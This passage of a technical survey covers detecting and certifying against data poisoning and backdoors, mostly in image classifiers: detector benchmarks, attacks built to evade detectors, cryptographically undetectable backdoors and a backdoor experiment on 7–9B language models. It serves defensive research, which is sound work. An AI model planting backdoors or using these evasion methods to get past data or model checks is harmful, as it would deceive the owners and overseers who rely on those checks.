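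An owner who has a suspicious input from actual use has a better chance of detecting poisoning. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies a related method mainly to such inputs and tests it against seven kinds of backdoor. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, where detection is hardest, its best version for inputs in use scored 0.63 on a combined measure of clean accuracy and attack success, slightly above the best rival's 0.59.

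### Why a few trusted images help

All of these methods estimate what is normal from data that may be poisoned, and natural variety can look like an attack. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method of the same name, which uses 30 trusted images per class.

SCR takes the features $h_i$ of each suspect image and finds the weighted average of the trusted images with the same label that comes closest to them. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. What the average cannot reproduce is the residual:

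$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{\text{trusted}}$$

Suppose there are two features and two trusted speed-limit images, one taken in sunshine at (0, 0) and one in rain at (4, 0). A clean rainy image at (4, 0) and a planted image at (2, 2) are both at distance 2 from the class centre at (2, 0), so the centre filter can't distinguish them. But a linear combination of the trusted images can reproduce the rainy image exactly, while the closest combination to the planted image leaves a residual of (0, 2).

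A large residual could still come from an honest image unlike any of the trusted ones. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images share:

1. For each class, it fits a mixture of two groups to the residuals, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift $u$.
2. It compares the size of $u$ across classes and examines only those where the shift is far above the median.
3. In those classes, it scores each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of $u$.
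4. It flags scores above a threshold, which it calculates by treating each trusted image in turn as a suspect.

The second step prevents most false alarms. Without it, SCR flagged 47% to 63% of clean images, because nearly every class has some incidental shift. Replacing the weighted average with the plain class mean reduced the share of planted images it detected on Tiny ImageNet from 99.8% to 44.4%.

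### Many detectors against many attacks

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors, using twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Most poison rates were 1% or 5% of the dataset, though some were as low as 0.1%. Each cell gives the average percentage of poisoned images detected, followed by the percentage of clean images flagged.

| Detector | What it examines | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
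|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | Predictions with some neurons switched off | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 |
| SCAn | Features, split into class identity and variation | 40.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 65.7 / 0.0 |
| Beatrix | Relations between features | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 |
| SAM-Beatrix | The same, after training that amplifies backdoors | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
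| FLARE | Features from several layers | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |
| AGPD | Gradients of the features | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 |
| Confusion Training | Ease of fitting | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| SPECTRE | Spectral signatures with robust statistics | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| SCR | Residuals from trusted images | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |

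The averages combine all-or-nothing results. For example, on CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found every planted image when the trigger was a blended-in pattern, but none when it was a subtle reduction in colour levels. SPECTRE had an unusual advantage because the researchers supplied it with the target class and the number of planted images.

Because planted images are rare, SCR can flag as many clean images as planted ones even when its false alarm rate is low. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, it caught about 491 of 500 planted images but also flagged about 505 clean ones. SCR also needs 30 trusted images per class, which for Tiny ImageNet means checking 6,000 photographs, or 6% of the training set. The method assumes a single target class. If an attacker poisoned many classes, the median shift would rise and the poisoned classes might not stand out.

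*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) screens images before training by identifying the trigger and the object separately. Its detector found over 97% of poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and a German road sign dataset at poison rates from 5% to 15%.

Both of these studies used standard research datasets, including CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. Such balance is rare in real collections. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve existing detectors and their own against ten attacks on versions of CIFAR-10 with one large class and nine small ones. The attacker relabelled images from the small classes as the large one. RPP adds random noise to an image and flags it if the network's class probabilities change unusually little, because a trigger tends to keep working despite noise. The table averages the published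 results over the ten attacks, again with planted images found first and false alarms second.

| Detector | Large class 2 times the small ones | Large class 100 times the small ones |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 43 / 6 | 24 / 8 |
| Activation clustering | 37 / 18 | 15 / 2 |
| Confusion Training | 75 / 13 | 4 / 6 |
| TED | 88 / 12 | 60 / 19 |
| RPP | 91 / 11 | 71 / 13 |

Even in the milder setting, the two classic methods found fewer than half of the planted images, far below the results in their original papers. Lin and colleagues attribute the further decline to the large class dominating the statistics. RPP evaluates images one at a time and performs better, but it would wrongly discard 13% of clean images. In both comparisons, the developers of the top-ranked detector ran the tests.

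### Attackers who know the detector

Anomaly detectors work well against independent errors, but an attacker can coordinate the planted examples. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training procedure, the clean data and the test set, and tested five filters: the two based on class centres, a loss filter, a nearest-neighbour distance filter, and one that flags examples outside the main directions of variation. Planted examples that lie close together can pass the nearest-neighbour filter because each has several close neighbours. The researchers evaded the centre-based filters by searching only among examples those filters would accept.

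Poisoning 3% of the training data raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a spam detection dataset of emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, whichever filter the defender used. These results are for linear classifiers on text, so the figures don't carry over to image networks. The paper also tested one of its three attacks on images, where it was much less effective. It raised the error on dog and fish photographs from 1% to 8% and had almost no effect on the digits 1 and 7. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of features and the separation between classes explain such differences.

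More direct evidence on image backdoors comes from *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), which tests the assumption that poisoned and clean images separate in feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues designed two attacks that discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, so that poisoned images keep more of their ordinary features. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, plus some correctly labelled ones that also carried triggers. The table gives the percentage of mislabelled images that each detector removed.

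| Detector | Six earlier attacks | First new attack | Second new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8 to 98.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Activation clustering | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAn | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 to 100 | 6.9 | 0 |

After screening and retraining, the first backdoor still worked on at least 62% of triggered images and the second on at least 93%. The attacker controlled only the training data, not the training process. Qi and colleagues still found some difference between the poisoned and clean images when they used knowledge of which were which to draw the best boundary between them. The attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images.

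Some later detectors can use the signal that remains. SCR found 98.6% of the images planted by the first of these attacks on CIFAR-10, and AGPD found 97.0%, at a higher poison rate than in Qi and colleagues' main tests. These results show progress against a known attack, but that attack was designed to evade older detectors, so they are weak evidence of how well SCR would work against an attacker who targets it.

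Lin and colleagues tested RPP against attackers who know how it works. One attacker used a weaker trigger and compensated with more planted images. RPP found 99.7% of the planted images on balanced data, with 15.9% false alarms. It found only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Another attacker left the true labels on some triggered images, which lowered the detection rate to 90.0% on balanced data and 59.7% on the most unequal data.

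According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), every detector must assume something about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### Honest images that look suspicious

Most of the unusual images in a large dataset are not malicious. Some are mislabelled, such as a stop sign labelled "yield". Some are rare, such as a correctly labelled stop sign half covered in snow. Others are out of distribution, meaning they don't belong to the task, such as a photograph of a shop window among road signs. A filter that measures only distance or loss may flag all of these along with the poisoned images.

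The best clue that anomalous images are malicious is that they are coordinated. Unlike random labelling mistakes, which point in many directions in feature space, planted images with a common trigger tend to share one direction, so SCR looks for a shared shift. Chen and colleagues' retraining test helps with rare images, because a network trained without the snowy stop signs will often still recognise them as stop signs. It helps less with systematic mistakes. If one annotator always confused two signs, the new network would assign the images to the other class, just as it would for an attack. A person may therefore have to inspect the images. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the average image of each cluster or a mosaic of its members, which would make a "speed limit" cluster full of stop signs with Post-it notes easy to recognise as an attack.

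Deleting mislabelled or irrelevant images usually does no harm, but deleting rare ones may remove the only examples of a situation the classifier will meet. When Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, the method deleted 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large loss on a few images. If 10 of 200 stop signs in a dataset show snow, a filter that deletes the most unusual 5% could remove all 10, and accuracy on a test set with little snow would barely change.

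Yang and colleagues compared networks trained after SCR's screening with networks trained after removing exactly the planted images. Overall accuracy differed by less than 0.3 percentage points on all three datasets. In the target class, where SCR's false alarms fall, accuracy was lower after SCR's screening by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. Part of this gap may be chance variation between training runs, since networks trained on the original clean data also scored lower in that class than those trained after exact removal. These experiments don't separately measure the accuracy lost on rare images.

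An attacker could also place planted examples so that the filter removes especially useful legitimate ones, a possibility that Koh and colleagues raise but did not use in their own attacks. Owners can limit the damage by setting flagged images aside for inspection. They can also correct the labels. Chen and colleagues gave the planted digits their true labels and continued training, which removed the backdoor in 14 passes over those images. Training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

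## What can be proved about detecting poisoned data

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 of the 50,000 images in a training set, and a detector catches 96% of planted images and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It catches 240 of the planted images, misses 10 and flags 995 honest ones, so about four in five flagged images are honest. Most owners could do without 995 images. The ten missed images are the greater worry, because the two percentages do not bound what a network can learn from them.

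The 96% is usually measured on one attack. Catching 240 out of 250 images would suggest a true detection rate between about 93% and 98% only if future attackers drew their images at random from that attack. But attackers choose their images, and the next one can plant 250 like the ten that the detector missed. SPECTRE, for example, caught nearly all the mislabelled images in earlier attacks but very few in the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed.

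A worst-case bound has to hold for every set of images the attacker could plant, including sets designed with full knowledge of the detector. False alarms are easier to bound than misses, because the attacker doesn't choose the clean images.

### Bounding the damage after outlier removal

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bound the harm that undetected examples can do, instead of their number. The attacker adds $\rho n$ examples $D_p$ to $n$ clean ones $D_c$. A filter keeps only examples in an allowed region $F$, such as those close enough to their class centre, and the defender then trains a classifier by minimising a convex loss. The central inequality is

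$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F}\; \min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \;\le\; \min_\theta \Big[ \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \rho \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $L$ is the sum over a dataset. On the left, the attacker moves first and the defender trains on the result. On the right, the attacker moves second and already knows the classifier, so the best attack puts every planted example at the single allowed point with the highest loss. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the right-hand side is an upper bound, and any choice of $\theta$ gives a valid one.

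The algorithm alternates between finding the worst allowed point for the current classifier and adjusting the classifier to that point. The collected points form an attack, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage. For a convex loss, the lower and upper bounds approach each other as the number of steps grows, so the attack eventually does nearly as much damage as the upper bound allows.

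A small example shows how the filter affects the bound. Let each image be a single number $x$, with honest positives at 1 and honest negatives at −1, and let the loss be $\max(0, 1 - y\theta x)$ with $y = \pm 1$. The attacker adds 10% more examples. If the filter keeps examples within 0.5 of their class centre, the worst planted positive is at 0.5. Setting $\theta = 2$ gives zero loss on it and on all honest examples, so the bound is 0. If the filter keeps examples within 1.5, a planted positive can sit at −0.5. The best $\theta$ is then 1, which gives a loss of 1.5 on each planted example, so the bound is $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$.

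The result is approximate because it treats the average loss on clean training data as the test loss, and assumes that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. Steinhardt and colleagues tested it on linear classifiers with a filter that knew the true class centres. With 30% added poison, they bounded the test error at 7% for the digits 1 and 7, and at 10% for photographs of dogs and fish. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. But on film reviews, with the same filter, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have tens of thousands of word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to craft harmful examples that pass the filter.

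#### Filters fitted to poisoned data

In practice nobody knows the true centres, so the owner estimates them from the suspect data, and the attacker can shift the estimates. In the example, suppose the attacker adds 30% more examples, all at −1.4 and labelled positive. They lower the positive average from 1 to 0.1, which is exactly 1.5 away from them. The filter therefore accepts them, although they lie beyond the centre of the negative class.

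The same thing happened with real images. With estimated centres and 30% poison, an attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. Estimating the centres also weakens the mathematics, because mixing two attacks that pass the filter can produce one that doesn't, so the upper and lower bounds may no longer meet. Computing the upper bound also involved a random search, which can miss the worst case. For up to 5% poison, the calculated worst-case loss on the digits was still low.

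The bound has three restrictions for image classifiers. First, it doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex and an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. It can apply to a linear classifier on top of a trusted network's features, as in the experiment with dogs and fish. Second, calculating the bound requires clean data, so it can be used to evaluate a filter in advance but not to certify a dataset of unknown origin. Third, it limits only the average loss on ordinary images, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

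### Comparing suspect data with trusted data

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) does cover triggers. Its test looks for images on which a network trained on a trusted dataset and one trained on the suspect dataset strongly disagree.

For each image and each possible label, the test computes a p-value relative to each of the two datasets. The p-value is the share of the dataset's examples that fit their labels at least as badly as the image fits the proposed label. For each dataset, the labels with p-values above a threshold $\epsilon$ (not a perturbation radius here) form the image's prediction set. The test flags the image if its two prediction sets have no label in common.

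Suppose the image is a stop sign with a yellow square, and the threshold is 0.05:

| Case | "Stop" | "Speed limit" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data | 0.80 | 0.01 | stop |
| Suspect data, strong backdoor | 0.02 | 0.70 | speed limit |
| Suspect data, weaker backdoor | 0.10 | 0.70 | stop, speed limit |

The test flags the image under the strong backdoor. Under the weaker one, the network still scores "speed limit" higher than "stop", but "stop" is in both sets, so the test does not flag the image.

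The false-alarm guarantee requires honest images to be exchangeable with the examples in each dataset. The true label of an honest image then falls outside each prediction set with probability at most $\epsilon$, so it is in both sets with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. The paper gives the slightly higher figure $(1 - \epsilon)^2$ by treating the two comparisons as independent, which they can't be when they share the test image. At a threshold of 5%, this lowers the limit on false alarms only from 10% to 9.75%.

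The guarantee about misses covers attacks that are effective at the test's threshold $r$. An attack is effective at level $r$ if the trusted data give the attacker's label a p-value below $r$ (and below that of the true label), while the suspect data give only that label a p-value above $r$. The two prediction sets then share no labels at threshold $r$, so the test must flag the image. This holds for any trigger, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. However, the guarantee follows almost directly from the definition, and many attacks that would be useful to an attacker don't meet the definition at a low threshold. The weaker backdoor in the table is effective at level 0.10, so the owner would have to raise the threshold to 0.10 to catch it, which raises the limit on false alarms to about 20%.

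Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on held-out clean and triggered images. With a poison rate of 1% and a threshold of 0.05, it missed 1.4% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 1.7% of triggered German road signs, with false-alarm rates of 1.6% and zero, respectively. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the attack worked on 87.8% of the triggered road signs and the method missed 27.5%. Even if every failed attack was among the misses, at least roughly 15% of triggered signs both fooled the network and went undetected. They also chose new images to poison in each pass over the data, which an attacker who supplies a fixed dataset can't do.

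The method also caught most cases of Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that makes small changes to training images. The attack succeeded in 35% of trials. The method missed 9% of cases, with 3% false alarms.

The test's main drawback is that it needs trusted data. In the trigger experiments, the trusted dataset was the whole training set before poisoning. An owner who has that dataset could train on it directly, so the test is best suited to protecting clean data from later tampering. Nobody knows how small the trusted dataset can be.

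### RPP's two theorems

The RPP detector flags images whose class probabilities change unusually little under noise. It needs far less trusted data, typically 100 images. Lin and colleagues, who developed it, call it certified and prove one theorem about false alarms and one about detection.

The theorem about false alarms uses a ranking argument. RPP computes its score for each trusted image and, for a target rate of 5%, sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 100 scores. A clean new image is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. The paper's limit of 6% holds on average over possible sets of trusted images. The paper states it for any given set, which is too strong, because a particular set of 100 can easily give a rate anywhere from 2% to 11%.

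Measured false-alarm rates went well beyond that range, running from 1.2% to 31.2% at the same 5% setting across four datasets with different degrees of class imbalance. This is probably because the suspect and trusted images weren't exchangeable. The network had trained on the suspect images but presumably not on the trusted ones, and training on an image can make the network's predictions for it more stable. Clean training images would then score lower than trusted images, and RPP would flag too many clean images.

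The detection theorem concerns the L2 size of the trigger $\delta$. It states that RPP is guaranteed to detect a triggered image if

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the attacker's class for the triggered image, $\bar p_t$ is an upper limit on that probability for the noisy image without the trigger, $\sigma$ is the noise level, and $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the triggered image's score. Nobody can compute $\zeta$ directly, so the developers use the detection threshold instead. But an image counts as detected when its score is at most the threshold, so this step assumes that the triggered image is detected, which is what the proof is supposed to show.

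The proof in fact establishes a lower limit on the score:

$$\text{score} \;\ge\; p - \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

RPP flags images with low scores, so a guarantee of detection needs an upper limit on the score. With $p = 0.99$, $\bar p_t = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and a threshold of 0.5, the theorem's guarantee covers triggers of size 1.26 or more. For a trigger of size 1, the score is at least 0.60, so RPP misses the image. For a trigger of size 1.5, the score is at least 0.40, so it could still be above the threshold. If noise destroys the trigger, the score can be close to 1, whatever the trigger's size. The formula can therefore show that a trigger is too small for RPP to catch, but not that RPP will catch a larger one.

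Lin and colleagues tested the theorem with BadNets triggers of size 0.8 or more, and RPP found 84.5% to 100% of the planted images. These are good results, but they were measured rather than proved, like the 96% at the start of this section.

### When a backdoor is also a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* explains why some assumption is unavoidable. In one demonstration, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels, which were still correct, unchanged. Adding a hat to an image of something else then pushed the trained network towards "cat". In another, a small picture of a tennis ball made a network trained on unaltered ImageNet predict "tennis ball". Earlier work had found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

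The paper argues from such examples, but there is also a simple general argument. Suppose that some cats in a dataset wear hats, and either their owners dressed them up or an attacker did. If the files are the same in both cases, any detector that looks only at the files flags the same images in both, so it's wrong in at least one. More computing power or a better network wouldn't help.

The researchers solve this by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average margin on images with a given feature when $k$ training images have that feature. The feature's strength is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the effect of one more example. They estimate these effects by training 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset and fitting a linear function that predicts each margin from the training images used. If the linear fit is accurate enough and the backdoor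 is sufficiently stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of images, the planted images are the unique solution of an optimisation problem.

Solving that problem exactly requires knowing the number of planted images and is NP-hard. Even a simplified version took a commercial solver several days. The researchers therefore used a local search, which doesn't have the guarantee. In eight tests on CIFAR-10, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one test) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from as little as 11% to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

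The assumption failed in one of the eight tests, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the dataset. Half of the planted images were enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding one more had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. An attacker can hide from this measure by planting more images than necessary, unless the owner tries training subsets of several sizes.

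### Spare capacity

Whether a backdoor can exist depends on how much a classifier can memorise beyond its task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines *memorisation capacity* as the number of separate regions outside the real data that a family of classifiers can label in any way while still classifying the real data correctly.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$, which lies between −1 and 1, and $x_2$, which is 0 in every clean image. The classifier predicts the sign of $x_1 + w x_2$. Clean images don't constrain $w$, because it is multiplied by $x_2 = 0$. An attacker can use training images with $x_2 = 1$ and negative labels to push $w$ down to −2, and the classifier then labels every image with this trigger ($x_2 = 1$) as negative. In general, if clean images occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity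 of at least $d - s$.

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack exists if and only if the capacity is at least one, counting only regions that the permitted triggers can reach. The theorem covers two classes and a learner that fits the training data without errors. It also shows that the number of planted examples sufficient for an attack depends on the complexity of the classifier family and the success rate the attacker wants, not on the number of honest examples. Collecting more honest images therefore reduces the share that an attacker needs to plant, so a rule such as "less than 0.1% is harmless" can't be safe for datasets of every size. Large image networks can memorise random labels, so they presumably have ample spare capacity.

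Under the same framework, owners who know the set of possible triggers can either detect the attack or get a classifier that resists it. They train the classifier to give each training image its label under every one of those triggers. A correctly labeled stop sign must then be classified as "stop" with a yellow square on it, while a planted stop sign with the same square must be classified as "speed limit". If there are many planted images, no classifier can fit both kinds, so the training loss stays high and reveals the attack. If the loss becomes low, the classifier resists all the listed triggers. This worked as predicted in a trial on handwritten digits, but the proof assumes that training finds the true minimum of the loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

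Manoj and Blum also proved that, in this setting and given enough clean data, a method for filtering out enough planted images yields a method for learning a classifier that resists every permitted trigger, and vice versa. However, the share of poison that each method can tolerate differs by a factor of two.

### Effective poison with a weak signal

Some detectors measure how sharply a trained network's loss curves as the pixels change. A strong backdoor often makes the loss curve most in the direction of the trigger, which can reveal the trigger. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves that this signal can vanish while the attack keeps working.

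The proof is for kernel regression, which predicts a new image's score from its similarity to each training image. Suppose that many planted images form a tight cluster and a triggered test image lies at a distance $r$ from it. With an exponential kernel of length scale $\ell$, the similarity is $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$. The attack's effect on the score is proportional to this similarity, and the curvature it adds is

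$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4} \times (\text{effect})^2$$

With $\ell = 1$ and an effect of at most 1, a distance of 1 gives an effect of 0.61 and a curvature of 0.37. At a distance of 0.1, the effect is 0.995 and the curvature is 0.01. The closer attack is stronger, but the curvature used to detect it is 37 times smaller and can be hard to distinguish from that of clean data. A linear kernel has no regime in which a strong attack produces such a weak signal.

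In experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks began to succeed at poison rates too low for the trigger to appear in the main direction of curvature. The theorem doesn't cover such networks. It also concerns curvature in pixel space, so it doesn't prove that feature-based methods such as spectral signatures must fail.

Granziol proposes penalising how fast the loss changes with the pixels. The penalty weakens the poison, but he proves that in kernel regression it also always reduces the model's ability to fit its training data. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's result, since the defence works by removing some of the capacity that the attacker needs.

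### Backdoors hidden with cryptography

An attacker who trains the network can do much more than one who only poisons its data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and others showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such an attacker can add a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

One construction uses a digital signature: the altered network checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, and changes its answer if so. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a person who can only query the network will never find an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights can see it, however. A second construction cannot be detected even by reading the weights, but it works only for certain simple learners that start from random features. The attacker draws the random numbers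 from a special distribution that looks like ordinary noise. The training algorithm can then run exactly as prescribed, so an audit of the training steps would find nothing wrong.

This also limits verification. Every input to the backdoored model has a misclassified neighbour, so a sound verifier can't certify the model's prediction at a radius that includes that neighbour. An efficient verifier that could certify honestly trained models of the same kind at that radius would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the proof rules out.

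These constructions require control of the weights or of the randomness in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot get the same protection by poisoning data alone if the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels. Training on the poisoned data teaches the network the secret rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

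Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave the expected result. The attacker could install the rule and the defender could recover it when the secret was a single position in the text, but both performed no better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

However, the theorem doesn't give the owner of an image dataset a detector, because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or not. An owner who could label enough planted images wouldn't need a detector. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the training images themselves against a secret rule.

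### What each guarantee adds

The positive results don't contradict the argument about hats, because each one uses something that the suspect files don't contain.

| Result | What it limits | Added assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Average loss after filtering | True class centres, convex loss | Backdoors, neural networks |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Misses and false alarms | A trusted dataset, attacks effective at the chosen threshold | Weaker attacks |
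| Lin and colleagues | Average false alarms | Trusted images exchangeable with the honest suspect ones | Misses |
| *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* | Misses and false alarms | The backdoor is the strongest feature, its size is known | Weaker backdoors, fast exact search |
| Manoj and Blum | Errors under any listed trigger | A complete list of triggers, exact training | Triggers not on the list |

All five also assume that the owner trains the network honestly, so none conflicts with the cryptographic constructions. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound is compatible with the theorem about spare capacity too, because a backdoor can use that capacity without affecting the average loss on clean images.

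The assumptions about trusted data are the easiest for an owner to meet, because people can photograph and label the images themselves. The attacker decides whether an attack is strong enough to be caught and whether it uses a trigger from the list. A guarantee that doesn't depend on which images the attacker chooses has to limit how much any $k$ planted examples can change a prediction, whether or not anyone finds them.

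## Certificates that hold even if some training data are poisoned

An owner can limit the effect of $k$ planted images without finding them. The owner can train many networks so that each planted image is used to train only one of them, or train a single network and calculate how far the planted images could have moved its parameters.

### One vote per planted image

Levine and Feizi took the first approach, which they call *partition aggregation*. The owner divides the training set into $m$ parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each image to a part. Their rule adds up the image's pixel values, divides the sum by $m$ and uses the remainder to choose the part. The owner then trains one network on each part, and the class that gets the most votes from these networks becomes the prediction.

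The rule that assigns images to parts must depend only on the image itself. If the owner assigned images to the parts in turn, inserting one image at the front would move every other image to the next part and change all the networks. Training must also be repeatable, so the owner sorts the images within each part and fixes the random seed. Inserting or deleting one image then changes only one part, one network and at most one vote.

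Suppose that 250 networks classify a stop sign. 140 vote "stop", 60 vote "speed limit", and the other 50 votes are spread over other classes. The attacker does best by switching votes from "stop" to "speed limit", because each switch reduces the lead of 80 by two. After 40 switches the two classes are tied at 100. If ties favour "stop", the label is certified for 40 insertions or deletions, and otherwise for 39. In general, if $n_c$ networks vote for the winning class $c$, the certified budget is

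$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if a tie would go to $c'$ and 0 otherwise.

The guarantee is deterministic, and its proof makes no assumption about what the planted images look like. It holds even if an attacker knows the hash function, sends each planted image to a different part of the training data, and takes over the network trained on that part with that single image.

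Altering an existing image can count as two changes, because its pixel sum may change and move it to a different part. This changes both parts, so the attacker can win two votes. A certificate for 40 insertions or deletions therefore covers 20 altered images. Changing only a label does not change the pixel sum, so with this hash function it affects only one part.

### What small training parts cost

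Each network learns from a small share of the data, which lowers its accuracy. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10 and the German road signs. The last column is the largest budget at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
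| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

When the training data are split into 100 parts, each road-sign network trains on about nine images per class. The best CIFAR-10 result in the table is far below the 99.44% that an ordinary classifier can reach.

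More parts allow larger certificates, since the budget can never exceed $m/2$ even if all $m$ networks agree. In a later run on CIFAR-10, 50 parts certified more test images than 250 parts for a budget of 10 (46.44% versus 44.31%), but fewer for a budget of 20 (19.36% versus 34.01%).

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its networks learn from as few examples as possible. Large improvements would have to come from networks that need less data.

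### Getting more from the same data

Improvements by a constant factor still matter at these budgets. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* introduces *finite aggregation*, which uses overlapping training sets. Instead of splitting the data into 50 parts, the owner might split it into 800 buckets and train 800 networks, each on 16 buckets. Each network still trains on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a planted image reaches 16 of the 800 networks, the same 2% of the votes as before.

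The gain comes from looking at how those 16 networks vote. Suppose that ten vote "stop", two vote "speed limit" and four vote for something else. An image planted in their bucket can reduce the lead of "stop" over "speed limit" by two votes for each of the ten, one for each of the four and none for the two that already vote "speed limit". The lead therefore shrinks by at most 24 votes, whereas a certificate that ignored the individual votes would have to allow for 32. The label is safe for a budget of $k$ if the $k$ most damaging buckets together cannot close its lead over any other label.

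*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) also uses the votes for losing classes. After a first round, every network chooses between the top two classes according to its scores for them. In the example, if 30 of the 50 remaining networks prefer "stop" and 20 prefer "speed limit", the second round ends 170 to 80 and the budget rises from 40 to 45. This assumes that no other class would do better against "stop" in a second round. The attacker can also push "stop" out of the top two in the first round or replace its opponent, so the certificate is based on whichever attack needs the least poisoning. The run-off needs no extra training, and it raised certified accuracy by up to 3.14 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on road signs.

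The next table gives certified accuracy in percent for different limits on the number of insertions and deletions, with 50 parts or the equivalent. Finite aggregation used the 800 networks described above. The run-off method in the table also used 800, but trained 16 on each of 50 separate parts and averaged their scores before the vote.

| Dataset | Method | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
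| CIFAR-10 | Partition aggregation | 58.07 | 46.44 | 33.46 | 19.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Finite aggregation | 60.55 | 48.85 | 34.61 | 19.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Run-off, 16 networks per part | 61.87 | 52.71 | 41.51 | 27.47 |
| Road signs | Partition aggregation | 82.32 | 74.15 | 64.14 | not reported |
| Road signs | Finite aggregation | 82.71 | 74.66 | 63.77 | 47.52 |
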